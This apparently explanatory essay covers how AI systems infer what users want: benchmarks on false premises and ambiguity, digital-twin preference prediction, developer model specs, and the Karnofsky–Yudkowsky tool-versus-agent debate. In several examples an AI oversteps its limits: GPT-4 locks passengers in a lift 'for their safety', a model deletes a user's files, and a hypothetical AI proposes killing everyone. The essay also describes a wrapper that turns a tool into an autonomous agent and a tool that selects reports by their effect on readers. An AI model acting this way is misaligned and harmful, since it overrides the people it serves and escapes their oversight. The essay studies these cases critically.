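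The team then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results in a given scenario didn't predict those of real people. Many tests of how well models read their users rely on simulated users, so the results are probably too optimistic.

### Ambiguity, false premises and hidden goals

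Later models still have trouble with false assumptions. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 585 questions about cancer for *Cancer-Myth*, each containing a false assumption. For instance, a patient might ask how to cope now that treatment is impossible, when it is still possible. No model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, corrected the assumption more than 43% of the time. They looked for questions that models answer badly, so the failure rate on ordinary patients' questions should be lower.

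They also tried instructing the models to watch for false assumptions. With carefully tuned instructions, the success rate rose to 80%, but the models then wrongly reported false assumptions in 41% of a separate set of questions that had none. This over-reading would be a serious fault in practice if most patients' questions are sound, because the models would often correct patients who had made no mistake.

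Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't seem to notice defective questions any better than other models do. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they shouldn't simply answer, including ones with missing details or false premises. Training a model to reason made it about 24% worse, on average, at withholding an answer. In preliminary experiments, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) found that reasoning models handled ambiguity no better than ordinary ones, although they were slower and cost much more to run.

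Hard evidence on implied meaning is scarcer. *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (Chang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that take sarcasm at face value, respond to the end of a message while ignoring the distress in an earlier one, or settle on a default reading of a vague request without checking it. The survey illustrates these failures more than it measures them.

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) measured literalness and over-reading in the same experiment. Their motivating example is a bank customer who tells a chatbot to pay his rent without mentioning his other goals. He expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot does what he asked, but it pays immediately from his current account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees.

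One study tested whether models can infer a user's unstated goals, using 500 generated planning problems in five standard domains. In each problem, the user has up to six goals but states only some of them, and is also wrong about the starting situation. The model is given the stated goals, the real situation, the situation as the user imagines it, and the plan the user expects, and must list all the user's goals. Suppose the user asks for block 5 to go on block 1, and his plan also puts block 3 on block 4. He may want that too, or block 3 may simply have been in the way. The model can err by taking the request too literally and ignoring the rest of the plan, or by over-reading the plan and treating every result as a goal.

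The table gives results for Google's Gemma 4 (26B) and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (27B), both fairly small models, under one of the two prompts. An answer counts as exactly right only if it includes every goal and adds no others.

| Domain | Unstated goals found (Gemma / Qwen) | Answers exactly right (Gemma / Qwen) | Answers that added a goal the user didn't have (Gemma / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 33% / 44% | 13% / 19% | 19% / 25% |
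| Making and serving sandwiches | 49% / 52% | 20% / 24% | 19% / 12% |
| Driving deliveries | 37% / 66% | 31% / 39% | 7% / 7% |
| Planetary rovers | 48% / 75% | 22% / 52% | 22% / 5% |
| Satellites taking images | 30% / 55% | 4% / 12% | 17% / 5% |

Gemma and Qwen missed goals much more often than they invented them. On the satellite problems, Qwen got 88% of its answers wrong but added a false goal in only 5%, so nearly all of its errors were omissions. Across both prompts, the two models added false goals in 3% to 39% of answers, depending on the domain. A third model, Mistral Small, did the opposite on the block problems, adding false goals in 82% of its answers under one prompt and 68% under the other. A single error rate would hide this difference, and a fix that helps Qwen could make Mistral worse.

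None of the models produced a question unprompted, but the prompts told them to name the goals in a single reply, which weakens this evidence. The problems also consist of formal facts about blocks and satellites, and the researchers removed the stated goals at random. General knowledge about people therefore couldn't help a model infer the missing goals, as it could with a customer who probably doesn't want overdraft fees. The results show how well these models infer purposes from a plan, not how often a chat assistant misunderstands a customer. The test also did not include larger systems such as GPT-6.

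### Asking the user

The obvious remedy is to ask the user questions. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to do this before listing the goals, and the models did much better in some domains. The bank's chatbot could have prevented the overdraft by asking which account to use and when.

A question helps only if it is the right one and the user knows the answer. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems that were each missing one fact and had them choose which question to ask. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning. Users may also be unable to answer the right question. A patient, for example, may not know whether her headache came on fast enough to count as sudden. In Sikes and Sreedharan's study, a language model that knew every goal played the user, so its answers were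 probably more useful than a real person's would be.

Each clarifying question also takes the user time, and spreading a request over several messages can make the final answer worse. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and gave them to models one at a time. Performance fell by 39% on average across six kinds of task. The models tended to attempt a full solution too early and then stick with it when later messages contradicted it. Asking a clarifying question before attempting an answer may avoid some of this, but the model still has to combine the user's reply with the original request.

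### Giving several readings

A system can also list the possible interpretations of a question and answer each one, as Saparina and Lapata trained a model to do. In one of their examples, a passage about the region of Silesia mentions several states that ruled it. A reader asks when Bohemia ruled there, and then, "What other state ruled it?" He could mean the state before Bohemia (Greater Moravia), the one after it (the early Polish state) or the one in the fourteenth century (the Holy Roman Empire). The model gives all three answers and states the interpretation behind each, so the reader can pick the one he meant.

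Training used two scores. For an ambiguous question, the score was the share of valid answers that the model found, so naming two of the three states would earn 2/3. For a clear question, the score was the share of the model's answers that were correct, which was meant to discourage over-reading. A model that gave the right answer along with two based on far-fetched readings would earn only 1/3.

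This only works on questions already identified as clear. On an ambiguous question, the training score doesn't penalise extra readings, so a model that finds all three states scores the same if it adds two silly readings. The format limits the number of extra readings, since the model should give no more than five in total.

In tests on questions about passages and requests to search databases, the trained model covered more of the valid answers than the approaches it was compared with. Human evaluators found that its readings were meaningful and explained the answers. Nobody had to write out readings for the training data, which needed only a set of acceptable answers for each question. Those answers can come from people who disagreed about the answer.

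The user still has to read the list and choose. That is easy with three states but not with "Is this medicine safe for me?", where the right answer could depend on many combinations of facts about the person. Saparina and Lapata suggest that asking may work better when there are more than five readings. Another limitation is that their method deals with unclear wording, which was not the main reason the medical searches failed. "Symptoms of" a disputed condition has one obvious reading, and a system could answer it perfectly without mentioning the dispute.

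### Training on what happens later

Models tend to answer straight away even when a clarifying question would help. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, blame a common training method. People compare two possible replies to a message and mark the better one, and the model learns to produce replies like the ones they chose. A rater who sees only the next reply will usually prefer an answer over a clarifying question, because the question hasn't yet helped the user.

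For each possible reply, they simulated how users with different readings of the question would respond, let the model continue, and then scored the reply by the answers those users eventually got. Under this scoring, a clarifying question can score higher than a guess, because it can lead to the right answer for every user. Training on these scores improved the match between the model's answers and the ones users wanted by 5% compared with ordinary training. Models trained this way were also slightly better at deciding when a clarifying question was unnecessary.

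*CollabLLM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to longer tasks, such as writing a document together. It scores each reply by simulating several continuations of the conversation, with a penalty for taking up the user's time. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. This is better evidence than a test with simulated users alone, but people can be satisfied with inaccurate answers, and training for satisfaction can encourage sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

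The main drawback is the need to simulate conversations. Each training example requires several simulated conversations instead of one reply, and the model learns to suit the simulated users. Bean's simulated patients poorly reflected how real patients behave. A model trained on users who always know what they want may learn to ask questions that real people can't answer.

### What developers tell their models to infer

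Companies also write down how their models should interpret requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public guide to model behavior, lists misunderstanding a task as a safety risk. Its example is a model that deletes all the files on a user's desktop when told to "clean up my desktop". In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says that when instructions conflict, the model should prioritize the "letter and spirit" of the higher-authority instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that in August 2026 the company clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, the problem in the medical searches and in *Cancer-Myth*.

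OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, the first being "faithfulness to human intent". According to the company's announcement, reproduced by Releasebot, the new version clarifies how the model should understand intent and use judgement in unfamiliar situations. It also revises the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects. The lost files are one such side effect, since a model could satisfy the words "clean up" by deleting them.

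Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave and has a central role in training them. It says that helpfulness doesn't mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user", and it breaks down what a user wants into several parts, including these:

- Immediate desires are what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments.
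- Final goals are the reasons behind the request. A programmer who asks for help with one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them.
- Unstated standards are things the answer should respect even though nobody mentioned them. The same programmer would be annoyed to get the code back in a different programming language.

In the earlier hay-fever question, the person's immediate desire is to know whether the tablets are safe, and the final goal is probably to stop sneezing without coming to harm. An unstated standard might be that the answer should be short enough to read while standing in a pharmacy. A good reply would mention drowsiness because it could lead to harm, and leave out most of the leaflet to keep the answer short.

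Both companies ask their models to look beyond the literal request, and Anthropic also uses its essay example to warn against going too far. The distinction between mentioning a bug and fixing it lets the model act on a guess about someone's goals without taking over. If the guess is wrong, telling the programmer about the second bug wastes a few seconds of her time, while rewriting that part of the program might waste an afternoon. This distinction is easier to apply than a general instruction to infer intent, because the model can compare the consequences of being wrong in each case.

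A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour, and Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to the document. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It used the companies' own models as judges, on the grounds that a model should at least follow its company's rules when judged by that company's own model. Even so, compliance differed by up to 20% between companies. The test covers all kinds of rules, so it doesn't show how often models break the ones about interpreting requests.

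The rules given to an AI also need interpretation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues told GPT-4, a model from 2023, that it was running a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. A previous passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4's answer was to lock them in the lift for their own safety, a reading of the rule that hardly any passenger would have accepted.

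The same team had a panel of models judge whether replies to 5,000 real chat scenarios followed particular rules, and the judges often disagreed when a rule was vague. They agreed more when the rules were rewritten to remove ambiguity, and also when they were given instructions for interpreting the rules, like those courts use for statutes. But judges can agree on the wrong reading. A panel could agree perfectly that "clean up my desktop" means deleting everything on it, even though the user wants to keep his files.

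## Questions whose answers depend on what people want

Some questions are directly about what people want. Suppose a family asks an AI about Ana, who is 81 and might leave her house for a flat near her son. The table lists questions they might ask, from least to most demanding. The questions generally get more demanding as their answers get further from anything the family could observe.

| Question | What makes an answer correct | What could check it | Harm if the family acts on a wrong answer |
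|---|---|---|---|
| What does Ana say she prefers? | It matches what she says | Asking her, then asking again later | Her son loses a deposit on a flat she never wanted |
| How would she react to living in the flat? | It matches how she feels and behaves once she is there | A trial month, or the move itself | She is miserable, and the house is gone |
| What did she mean by "sort out the house"? | It matches what she had in mind | Asking her, or looking at what else she said at the time | Her son sells the house when she wanted the roof mended |
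| Would she move if she knew the facts and had thought clearly? | It matches a choice she may never face | Giving her the facts and asking again, which is only a partial check | The family overrules her in the name of what she "really" wants |
| Should she move? | It follows from the right standard for weighing her safety, her independence and other people's needs | Facts can rule out some answers but can't settle the standard | She gives up something that matters more than what she gains |
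| What does the family want, if its members disagree? | It follows from their wishes by a fair rule | Asking everyone, which checks the wishes but not the rule | One person's wish passes for everybody's |

Ana is the authority on what she says she prefers, although she may say something different next week. She may also have no preference yet. Before she has seen any flats, for example, she may not care whether hers is on the ground floor. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* lists this lack of a preference among the problems with using preferences as a guide.

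A system could report Ana's preference correctly and still be wrong about how she would feel in the flat, because people who say they would love to live by the sea sometimes move there and hate it. A trial month would give some evidence, but nobody can fully test a prediction about an irreversible move before she makes it.

An instruction like "sort out the house" may not have a complete meaning. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's point that intentions belong to larger plans whose details people fill in later. Ana may have been thinking about the roof and not have considered selling. If so, the correct answer is that she hasn't decided, and a system that has to choose between "repair it" and "sell it" will be wrong either way.

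In *Alignment*, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues imagine a household robot that puts the cat in the oven when asked for a dinner with protein. If an oracle said the request meant cooking the cat, the family would laugh and ignore the answer. They might well believe a mistaken answer such as "she wants you to sell", which is more dangerous because it is plausible.

Ana's informed preference depends on things she may not know, such as how long people her age spend in hospital after a fall, or how fast the flat's service charge has been rising. She can't easily refute a wrong answer about that preference, because if she says she wants to stay, the family can reply that she would think differently if she understood the risks.

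The Oracle AI entry on LessWrong separates a predictor, which gives probabilities for future data, from an adviser, which answers the question "what we ought to do?" It calls the adviser's problem Friendly-AI-complete, meaning that solving it requires solving the whole problem of giving an AI good values. That seems too strong for everyday advice. If Ana asks which bus to take to the hospital, the system only has to assume that she wants to arrive on time. The question of whether she should move is much closer to the problem the entry describes, because the answer depends on how much independence is worth giving up for safety and how much her son's free evenings matter.

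Even knowing everything that each member of a group wants may not be enough to answer correctly. Suppose the family has three options: Ana stays at home with a carer, moves to the flat, or moves to a care home.

- Ana prefers home, then the flat, then the care home.
- Her son prefers the flat, then the care home, then home.
- Her daughter prefers the care home, then home, then the flat.

By two votes to one, the family prefers home to the flat, the flat to the care home, and the care home to home. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The system could break the cycle by giving Ana's wishes more weight, since it is her life, but that is a judgement about fairness that it can't derive from the rankings. Gabriel argues that the main task in such cases is to find a fair way to choose principles that people with different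 moral beliefs can accept, not to identify the one true moral theory. Someone must also decide who belongs to the group, and Gabriel asks, for example, whether animals and people not yet born should count.

### Technical questions with a purpose inside them

Like the questions about Ana, some questions that look like pure engineering depend on what people want. Suppose somebody asks an oracle how to make a perfect battery, and it knows two designs. The numbers are invented.

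| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy stored per kilogram | 400 watt-hours | 160 watt-hours |
| Number of full charges before it wears out | 500 | 6,000 |
| Price per kilowatt-hour of capacity | $300 | $80 |

In a drone that can carry two kilograms of battery, design A stores 800 watt-hours and design B stores 320, so the drone can fly about two and a half times as long on A. For someone storing solar power in a garage, weight hardly matters. Each kilowatt-hour of A's capacity costs $300 and delivers 500 kilowatt-hours over its life, or 60 cents per kilowatt-hour delivered. Each kilowatt-hour of B's capacity costs $80 and delivers 6,000, or about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Physics and chemistry alone can't determine which battery is better, because that depends on what the person wants it for.

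The questioner could list the properties he cares about, such as high energy density, easy recharging and no toxic waste. If the oracle considers only those properties, it might give him a design that meets all of them but requires scarce metals and a trillion-dollar factory in orbit. He didn't mention cost because it never occurred to him that anyone would ignore it.

When one design beats the others on every property, it doesn't matter how much weight each property gets. But somebody still has to decide which properties to compare and whether more of each is good or bad.

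Words such as "safe", "cure" and "side effect" work in the same way. Manufacturers sell diphenhydramine, an older antihistamine, both for hay fever and as a sleeping aid. The drug does the same thing in both bodies, but drowsiness is a side effect for the person with hay fever and the intended effect for the person who can't sleep. A cure removes a condition that somebody wants to be rid of, with consequences they would accept, so nobody would call a poison a cure if it killed the patient along with the tumour.

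Yudkowsky's point about natural categories in *Dreams of Friendliness* also applies to diphenhydramine, since a system could predict everything the drug does to the body without dividing its effects into wanted and unwanted ones.

A system that has read a lot of human writing has less trouble with these questions. For example, most people take hay-fever tablets for the same reason, so the system can learn from leaflets that drowsiness is a side effect. It is more likely to answer incorrectly when the asker has an unusual purpose, or when the product is new and nobody has written about what people want from it.

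Experts can also define the word "safe". A regulator could call a drug safe if it causes fewer than one serious reaction in 100,000 doses, and whether a drug meets that standard is then a factual question. But to choose the number, the regulator would have to decide how much harm is acceptable for a given amount of relief.

### Six answers for one seller

Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. These often coincide, so a case where they conflict helps show how they differ.

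Tom asks an AI what his advert should say to get the most money for his car. The gearbox slips on cold mornings. He plans to spend the money on a solo mountain climb, which he knows could kill him.

- If the AI follows his instructions, it gives him whatever wording would bring in the most money, including a false mileage.
- His expressed intention is to get a good price without ending up in court. The AI sticks to true statements and leaves out the gearbox, as Tom would.
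- His revealed preference is for a quick sale over a high price, since he accepted the first offer for the last three things he sold. The AI recommends a low price and "must go this weekend".
- His informed preference depends on something he doesn't know, which is that a £150 repair would add £600 to the price. The AI tells him to fix the gearbox first.
- On an objective view of his interests, he would be better off keeping the car and staying off the mountain. This differs from his informed preference because he understands the danger and would still rather go.
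- Values bring in the buyer. If Tom's society holds that sellers should disclose faults, and he sells the car unrepaired, the advert has to mention the gearbox even though this lowers the price.

Gabriel wrote his list to compare goals for an AI that acts, but it also matters for an AI that only answers questions. When Tom asks "What do I want my advert to say?", he could be asking about his intention, his habits or his informed preference, and a correct answer to one of these questions would be wrong for the others.

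Each of the six also has its own weakness. Behaviour fits too many explanations. A man who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise, fear lifts or be avoiding a neighbour. Preferences can also adapt to hardship. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having little. Ana may say she doesn't want a carer only because she has got used to the idea that she can't have one.

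Someone who knew every relevant fact could still have bad aims, such as hurting another person or spending his life counting blades of grass while his health and friendships deteriorate. Considering people's interests instead of their desires avoids some of this problem, because people broadly agree that health, shelter and relationships are good for them. But stealing might be in Tom's interest without his being entitled to do it.

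Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these standards, such as letting people direct the AI as they wish within limits that protect others. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. An oracle could therefore report any of them accurately and still help someone do something terrible.

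### How well models predict one person's answers

Researchers have tested how well language models answer questions about what people want by building "digital twins". A digital twin is a language model that receives detailed information about a real person and then answers new questions as that person would. The researchers compare the twin's answers with the person's own.

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and choices, which took each person about two and a half hours. The researchers held back the answers to some well-known experiments on judgement and a set of shopping decisions, and had the participants' digital twins predict them. Participants answered the held-back questions again at least two weeks after first answering them, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

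In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as privacy, hiring algorithms and sharing news. They also tested models given only a person's demographics, such as age, income and political party, and models given no information about the person.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses survey answers from 1,052 Americans and two-hour interviews that an AI interviewer conducted with them. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

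| Study | Simple baseline | Model with demographics only | Model with detailed personal information | The same people on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues | 59.2% (random guessing) | – | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | 62.9% (random guessing); 73.4% (model with no personal information) | 74.6% | 74.8% | – |
| Park and colleagues | 59.3% (the most common answer) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |

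Percentages in different rows aren't directly comparable because Park and colleagues count only exact matches, while the other two studies mostly give partial credit for near misses. For example, if a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%. Random guessing does so well because of this partial credit.

Toubia and colleagues report that their twins reached 88% of people's own consistency, but random guessing reaches 72% of it. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between guessing and retest that the twins closed, which is (71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2), or about 56%. In the study by Park and colleagues, the twins closed about 67% of the gap between the most common answer and retest.

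Peng and colleagues found much less encouraging results. Hundreds of answers about a person made predictions only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than demographics did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An accuracy of 74.8% means the twins' answers were off by an average of about a quarter of the scale, or 1.5 points on a seven-point scale.

The extra information did help distinguish between people. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's own rose from 0.15 with demographics to 0.20, where 0 would mean the twins' answers didn't track the differences between people at all and 1 would mean they tracked them perfectly. Correlation can rise without accuracy improving. If two people rate their loss of control at 2 and 4, predictions of 3 and 3 are each off by one point, and so are predictions of 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows who feels less in control.

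Park and colleagues may have got better results because they used a newer model or because their questions were easier to predict. The type of question probably matters a lot. Their twins could use a person's survey answers to predict that person's other attitudes, and the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and never got an average correlation above 0.23. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated Toubia's tasks with models including DeepSeek V4-Flash and got accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, no real improvement on the 2025 result. These comparisons don't include Opus 5.5 on Peng's questions, so the newer model could still have a large effect.

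Even Opus 5.5 did poorly at predicting how Park's participants would play economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. With interviews and surveys, its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the group's average choice for every participant gives an error of 0.28, and participants' own error on retest was 0.21. Two hours of someone talking about their life helped the model predict their opinions but not what they did with money. An oracle that reports Tom's stated preferences well may therefore poorly predict how he will behave when a buyer makes an offer.

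Past reactions of the same kind seem to help more. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), twins given a person's earlier ratings of messages predicted that person's later ratings better than conventional trained models and ordinary language models did. Noise in people's ratings limited how accurate any method could be.

Average accuracy can also hide the people a system understands worst. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's social-media posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The models did better for people near the middle of each trait than for those at the extremes, and adding someone's posts didn't reliably help. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so these results are dated, but any system that predicts roughly average answers for everyone will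 look good overall while failing people far from the average.

### How well models predict groups

A model can correctly predict how many people in a group want something without being able to identify which ones. Suppose 30 of a firm's 100 employees would accept a pay cut to avoid redundancies. A system that picks 30 names at random gets the total right, but on average only nine of its names are correct. The total is enough for a manager who wants to know whether the plan has majority support. If she uses the list to decide whose pay to cut, she will mostly cut the pay of people who object.

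*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 12 of the Twin-2K-500 experiments. One experiment offered people the same choice, described in terms of either gains or losses. The description changed people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers usually vary) and the twins' by 0.94. Yet among people who saw the same description, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. Several twins also got the group effect wrong, sometimes in the opposite direction.

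Predictions about groups aren't always accurate either. In Peng's studies, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average answer from about ten real people would have a similar error. For many questions of this kind, asking about two dozen people would therefore be more reliable than running thousands of twins.

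Purpose-built systems can do better on familiar kinds of question. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model and 50% for always predicting no difference. On new questions from types of survey it had seen, about 4.5 of every 100 predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with about 5.6 if the national figure were used for every group. The improvement is small because the national figure is already a good guess.

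Disagreement makes the task harder because people are often wrong about what the other side wants. In an earlier survey of 1,056 American partisans, Democrats and Republicans each greatly overestimated how negatively the other party viewed them. Wang and colleagues tested whether models could predict the size of four such overestimates, which averaged about 30 points. GPT-5.4's predictions were off by 23 points on average, and Qwen3.8-27B's by 16. A mediator who relied on GPT-5.4 could badly misjudge how much of the hostility came from these overestimates.

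Asking some of the people involved made the predictions much more accurate. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 a profile of each person and corrected its predictions with 25 real answers, its average error fell from 26 points to 15. With 500 answers, it fell below 4. The correction fixed the group averages but couldn't add missing knowledge about individuals. Even a perfect forecast of everyone's opinions wouldn't resolve the family's circular vote.

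### Why these results say little about informed preferences

All of these studies score predictions against what people said or did, and none tests whether a model can predict their informed preferences. A model could reproduce people's mistakes very accurately and still fail to predict what they would want without those mistakes.

Toubia asked participants to imagine a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their AI twins did. Zhang and Ma found refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4% in five other models. These answers were badly wrong as predictions of what people said.

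A system that is worse at predicting people's first answers might be better at predicting what they would say after thinking it over. Suppose that, of 100 people, 55 accept an offer and 45 refuse it, and that 25 of those who refused change their minds once somebody explains the figures. If nobody else changes their mind, a system that predicted every first answer perfectly would be right about 75 of the final answers, while a system that predicted everybody would accept would be right about 80.

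| System | Correct about first answers | Correct about informed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person's first answer perfectly | 100 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Predicts that everyone accepts | 55 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

On these invented numbers, the system with a perfect score on today's tests does worse on informed preferences. But the other system gives everyone the same answer without understanding anybody, and it is wrong about all 20 people who still refuse. Some of them may understand the odds but think it is worse to die from something they chose to take than from something they caught. Others may reasonably point out that the 10% applies only to people who catch the flu, and that nobody told them how likely that was.

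It would therefore be a mistake to treat the models' bias towards textbook rationality as insight into what people would want on reflection. Park and colleagues found that in the economic games, their twins' choices were closer to the most profitable ones than people's own choices were. But someone who shares her winnings because she cares about fairness isn't making an error that more information would correct.

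Retesting doesn't solve the problem, because it shows only whether people give the same answer again. Ana could say every fortnight that she wants to stay in her house, even if she never learned about the risk of a fall. In a direct test, researchers would record the system's prediction of what she would want once informed, give her the facts and time to think, and then ask her what she wants. The result would be stronger evidence than another study of first answers.

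Even so, the explanation might change Ana's values as well as her beliefs. In a LessWrong post, Stuart Armstrong suggested that if somebody could define the difference between human beliefs and values, an oracle could aim to make people's beliefs more accurate while leaving their values almost unchanged. He took this as a reason to suspect that the two will be hard to separate. A system that explains the risks to Ana could also frighten her into agreeing with its prediction.

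The researchers could have someone who doesn't know the system's prediction explain the facts to Ana. That person would still have to choose which facts to tell her. An hour on hip fractures might persuade her to move, and an hour on how often people who move lose touch with their old neighbours might persuade her to stay, even if everything she heard was true.

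## Choosing an answer: why accuracy, good results and satisfaction each fail alone

A system that answers questions, like a person explaining the facts to Ana, has to decide which true things to say, so it needs an answer criterion. In a 2011 email to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped found Skype, Holden Karnofsky sketched a design that takes this criterion from the user. Their exchange, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), calls the design a "Google Maps AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can think about any subject about as well as people can.

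### A program that plans and reports

The sketch is a few lines of code, which do the following:

1. Build a utility function from what the user typed. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and higher numbers mean that the user would like the outcome more.
2. Go through all possible actions one at a time and predict the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, larger than any person could read.
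3. Score each predicted outcome with the utility function.
4. Whenever an action beats the best score so far, keep it as the new leader.
5. Report the leader. The program breaks the action into parts and displays what it expects at different times and under different assumptions.

Karnofsky asks only for "human-quality" understanding in the first step. He thinks prediction is the one part that would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

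Suppose a patient asks how to get rid of a disease most cheaply. The first step might award 100 points if the disease is gone and subtract one point for every $100 spent. With invented figures, the program would then compare three actions like this:

| Action | Chance that the disease is gone | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 90% | $300 | 90 − 3 = 87 |
| Operation | 98% | $8,000 | 98 − 80 = 18 |
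| No treatment | 100%, because the patient dies | $0 | 100 |

The program recommends going without treatment, because the utility function leaves out the patient's wish to survive. A sensible person would not have read the question that way, so the program fails Karnofsky's first step. But his last step lets the patient catch the mistake. Its report shows the patient's death as the expected outcome, the patient adds "and I have to be alive afterwards", and the program runs again. Going without treatment now scores 0, and the tablets rank first.

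### Why Karnofsky expected no trickery

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* divides a tool's work into two steps. The tool first calculates which action would do best on some measure, given its data. It then summarises the calculation, including the likely effects along the way and the other actions that scored well. An agent would instead carry out the best action. A programmer who can separate the two steps can choose which second step to install, and Karnofsky says that most modern software allows this. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have simply displayed its top answers with a score beside each.

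The program searches through treatments for the one with the best outcome, but it doesn't search through possible reports for the one with the best effect on the reader. It might misread the question and put the wrong treatment first, but nothing in its search would favor hiding the mistake, because it doesn't choose reports by whether they get the patient to accept the recommendation. This is a better argument for the program's safety than the fact that it only gives advice.

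In an example from *Tools versus agents*, someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. If a tool lists both with their consequences, a person can reject the first.

Karnofsky told Tallinn that a greedy or malicious user could do enormous damage with such a system, though he thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let others check his actions. Tallinn was more worried about the prediction step. He pointed out that someone could write a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best action and carries out every answer. In his example, the query is which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work, but he saw it as a reason for security measures against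 reckless people, not as a reason to work out how to give an AI good values.

### Four unexplained parts

In a reply published in 2012, Yudkowsky wrote that the sketch contains four parts he called "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they work: grasping what the user wants, modelling the world, planning, and explaining the plan.

The first part is a single line of the program, but it has to do everything the railway clerk and the pharmacist did in the earlier examples. In 2012, no software came close to doing this. Language models now do it roughly, although the small ones that Sikes and Sreedharan tested often missed goals the user hadn't stated.

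For the second part, Karnofsky supposed that researchers would learn how the human brain turns data into predictions and run the same method on faster hardware. Yudkowsky objected that people don't get their best results from the brain's built-in methods. No one can look at a scrambled Rubik's Cube and see a solution of 20 moves or fewer. Researchers found such solutions by studying the puzzle's structure for decades and writing programs that work quite differently from a brain. To do better than those researchers, a system would also have to do original research and write new programs, which would make it much more complex than a calculator for consequences.

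Planning is difficult because no program can go through "all possible actions". A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so a computer that checked a billion every second would need almost 1,400 years, and a hospital is far more complex than a cube. Route planners use shortcuts that skip most of the routes. Some of these shortcuts guarantee only that the chosen route is at most, say, 10% longer than the shortest one. The answer therefore depends on the shortcuts as well as on what the user wants.

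Explaining an answer is harder than it looks. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A full explanation of why it moved a pawn would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, a medical system might output a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, and no human could tell whether it would work by reading the sequence. After a dozen answers like that, the designers will want the system to prefer plans that people can understand. If they write this preference into the utility function, the program will start to compare explanations by their effects on the reader, which removes the separation that Karnofsky's argument depends on.

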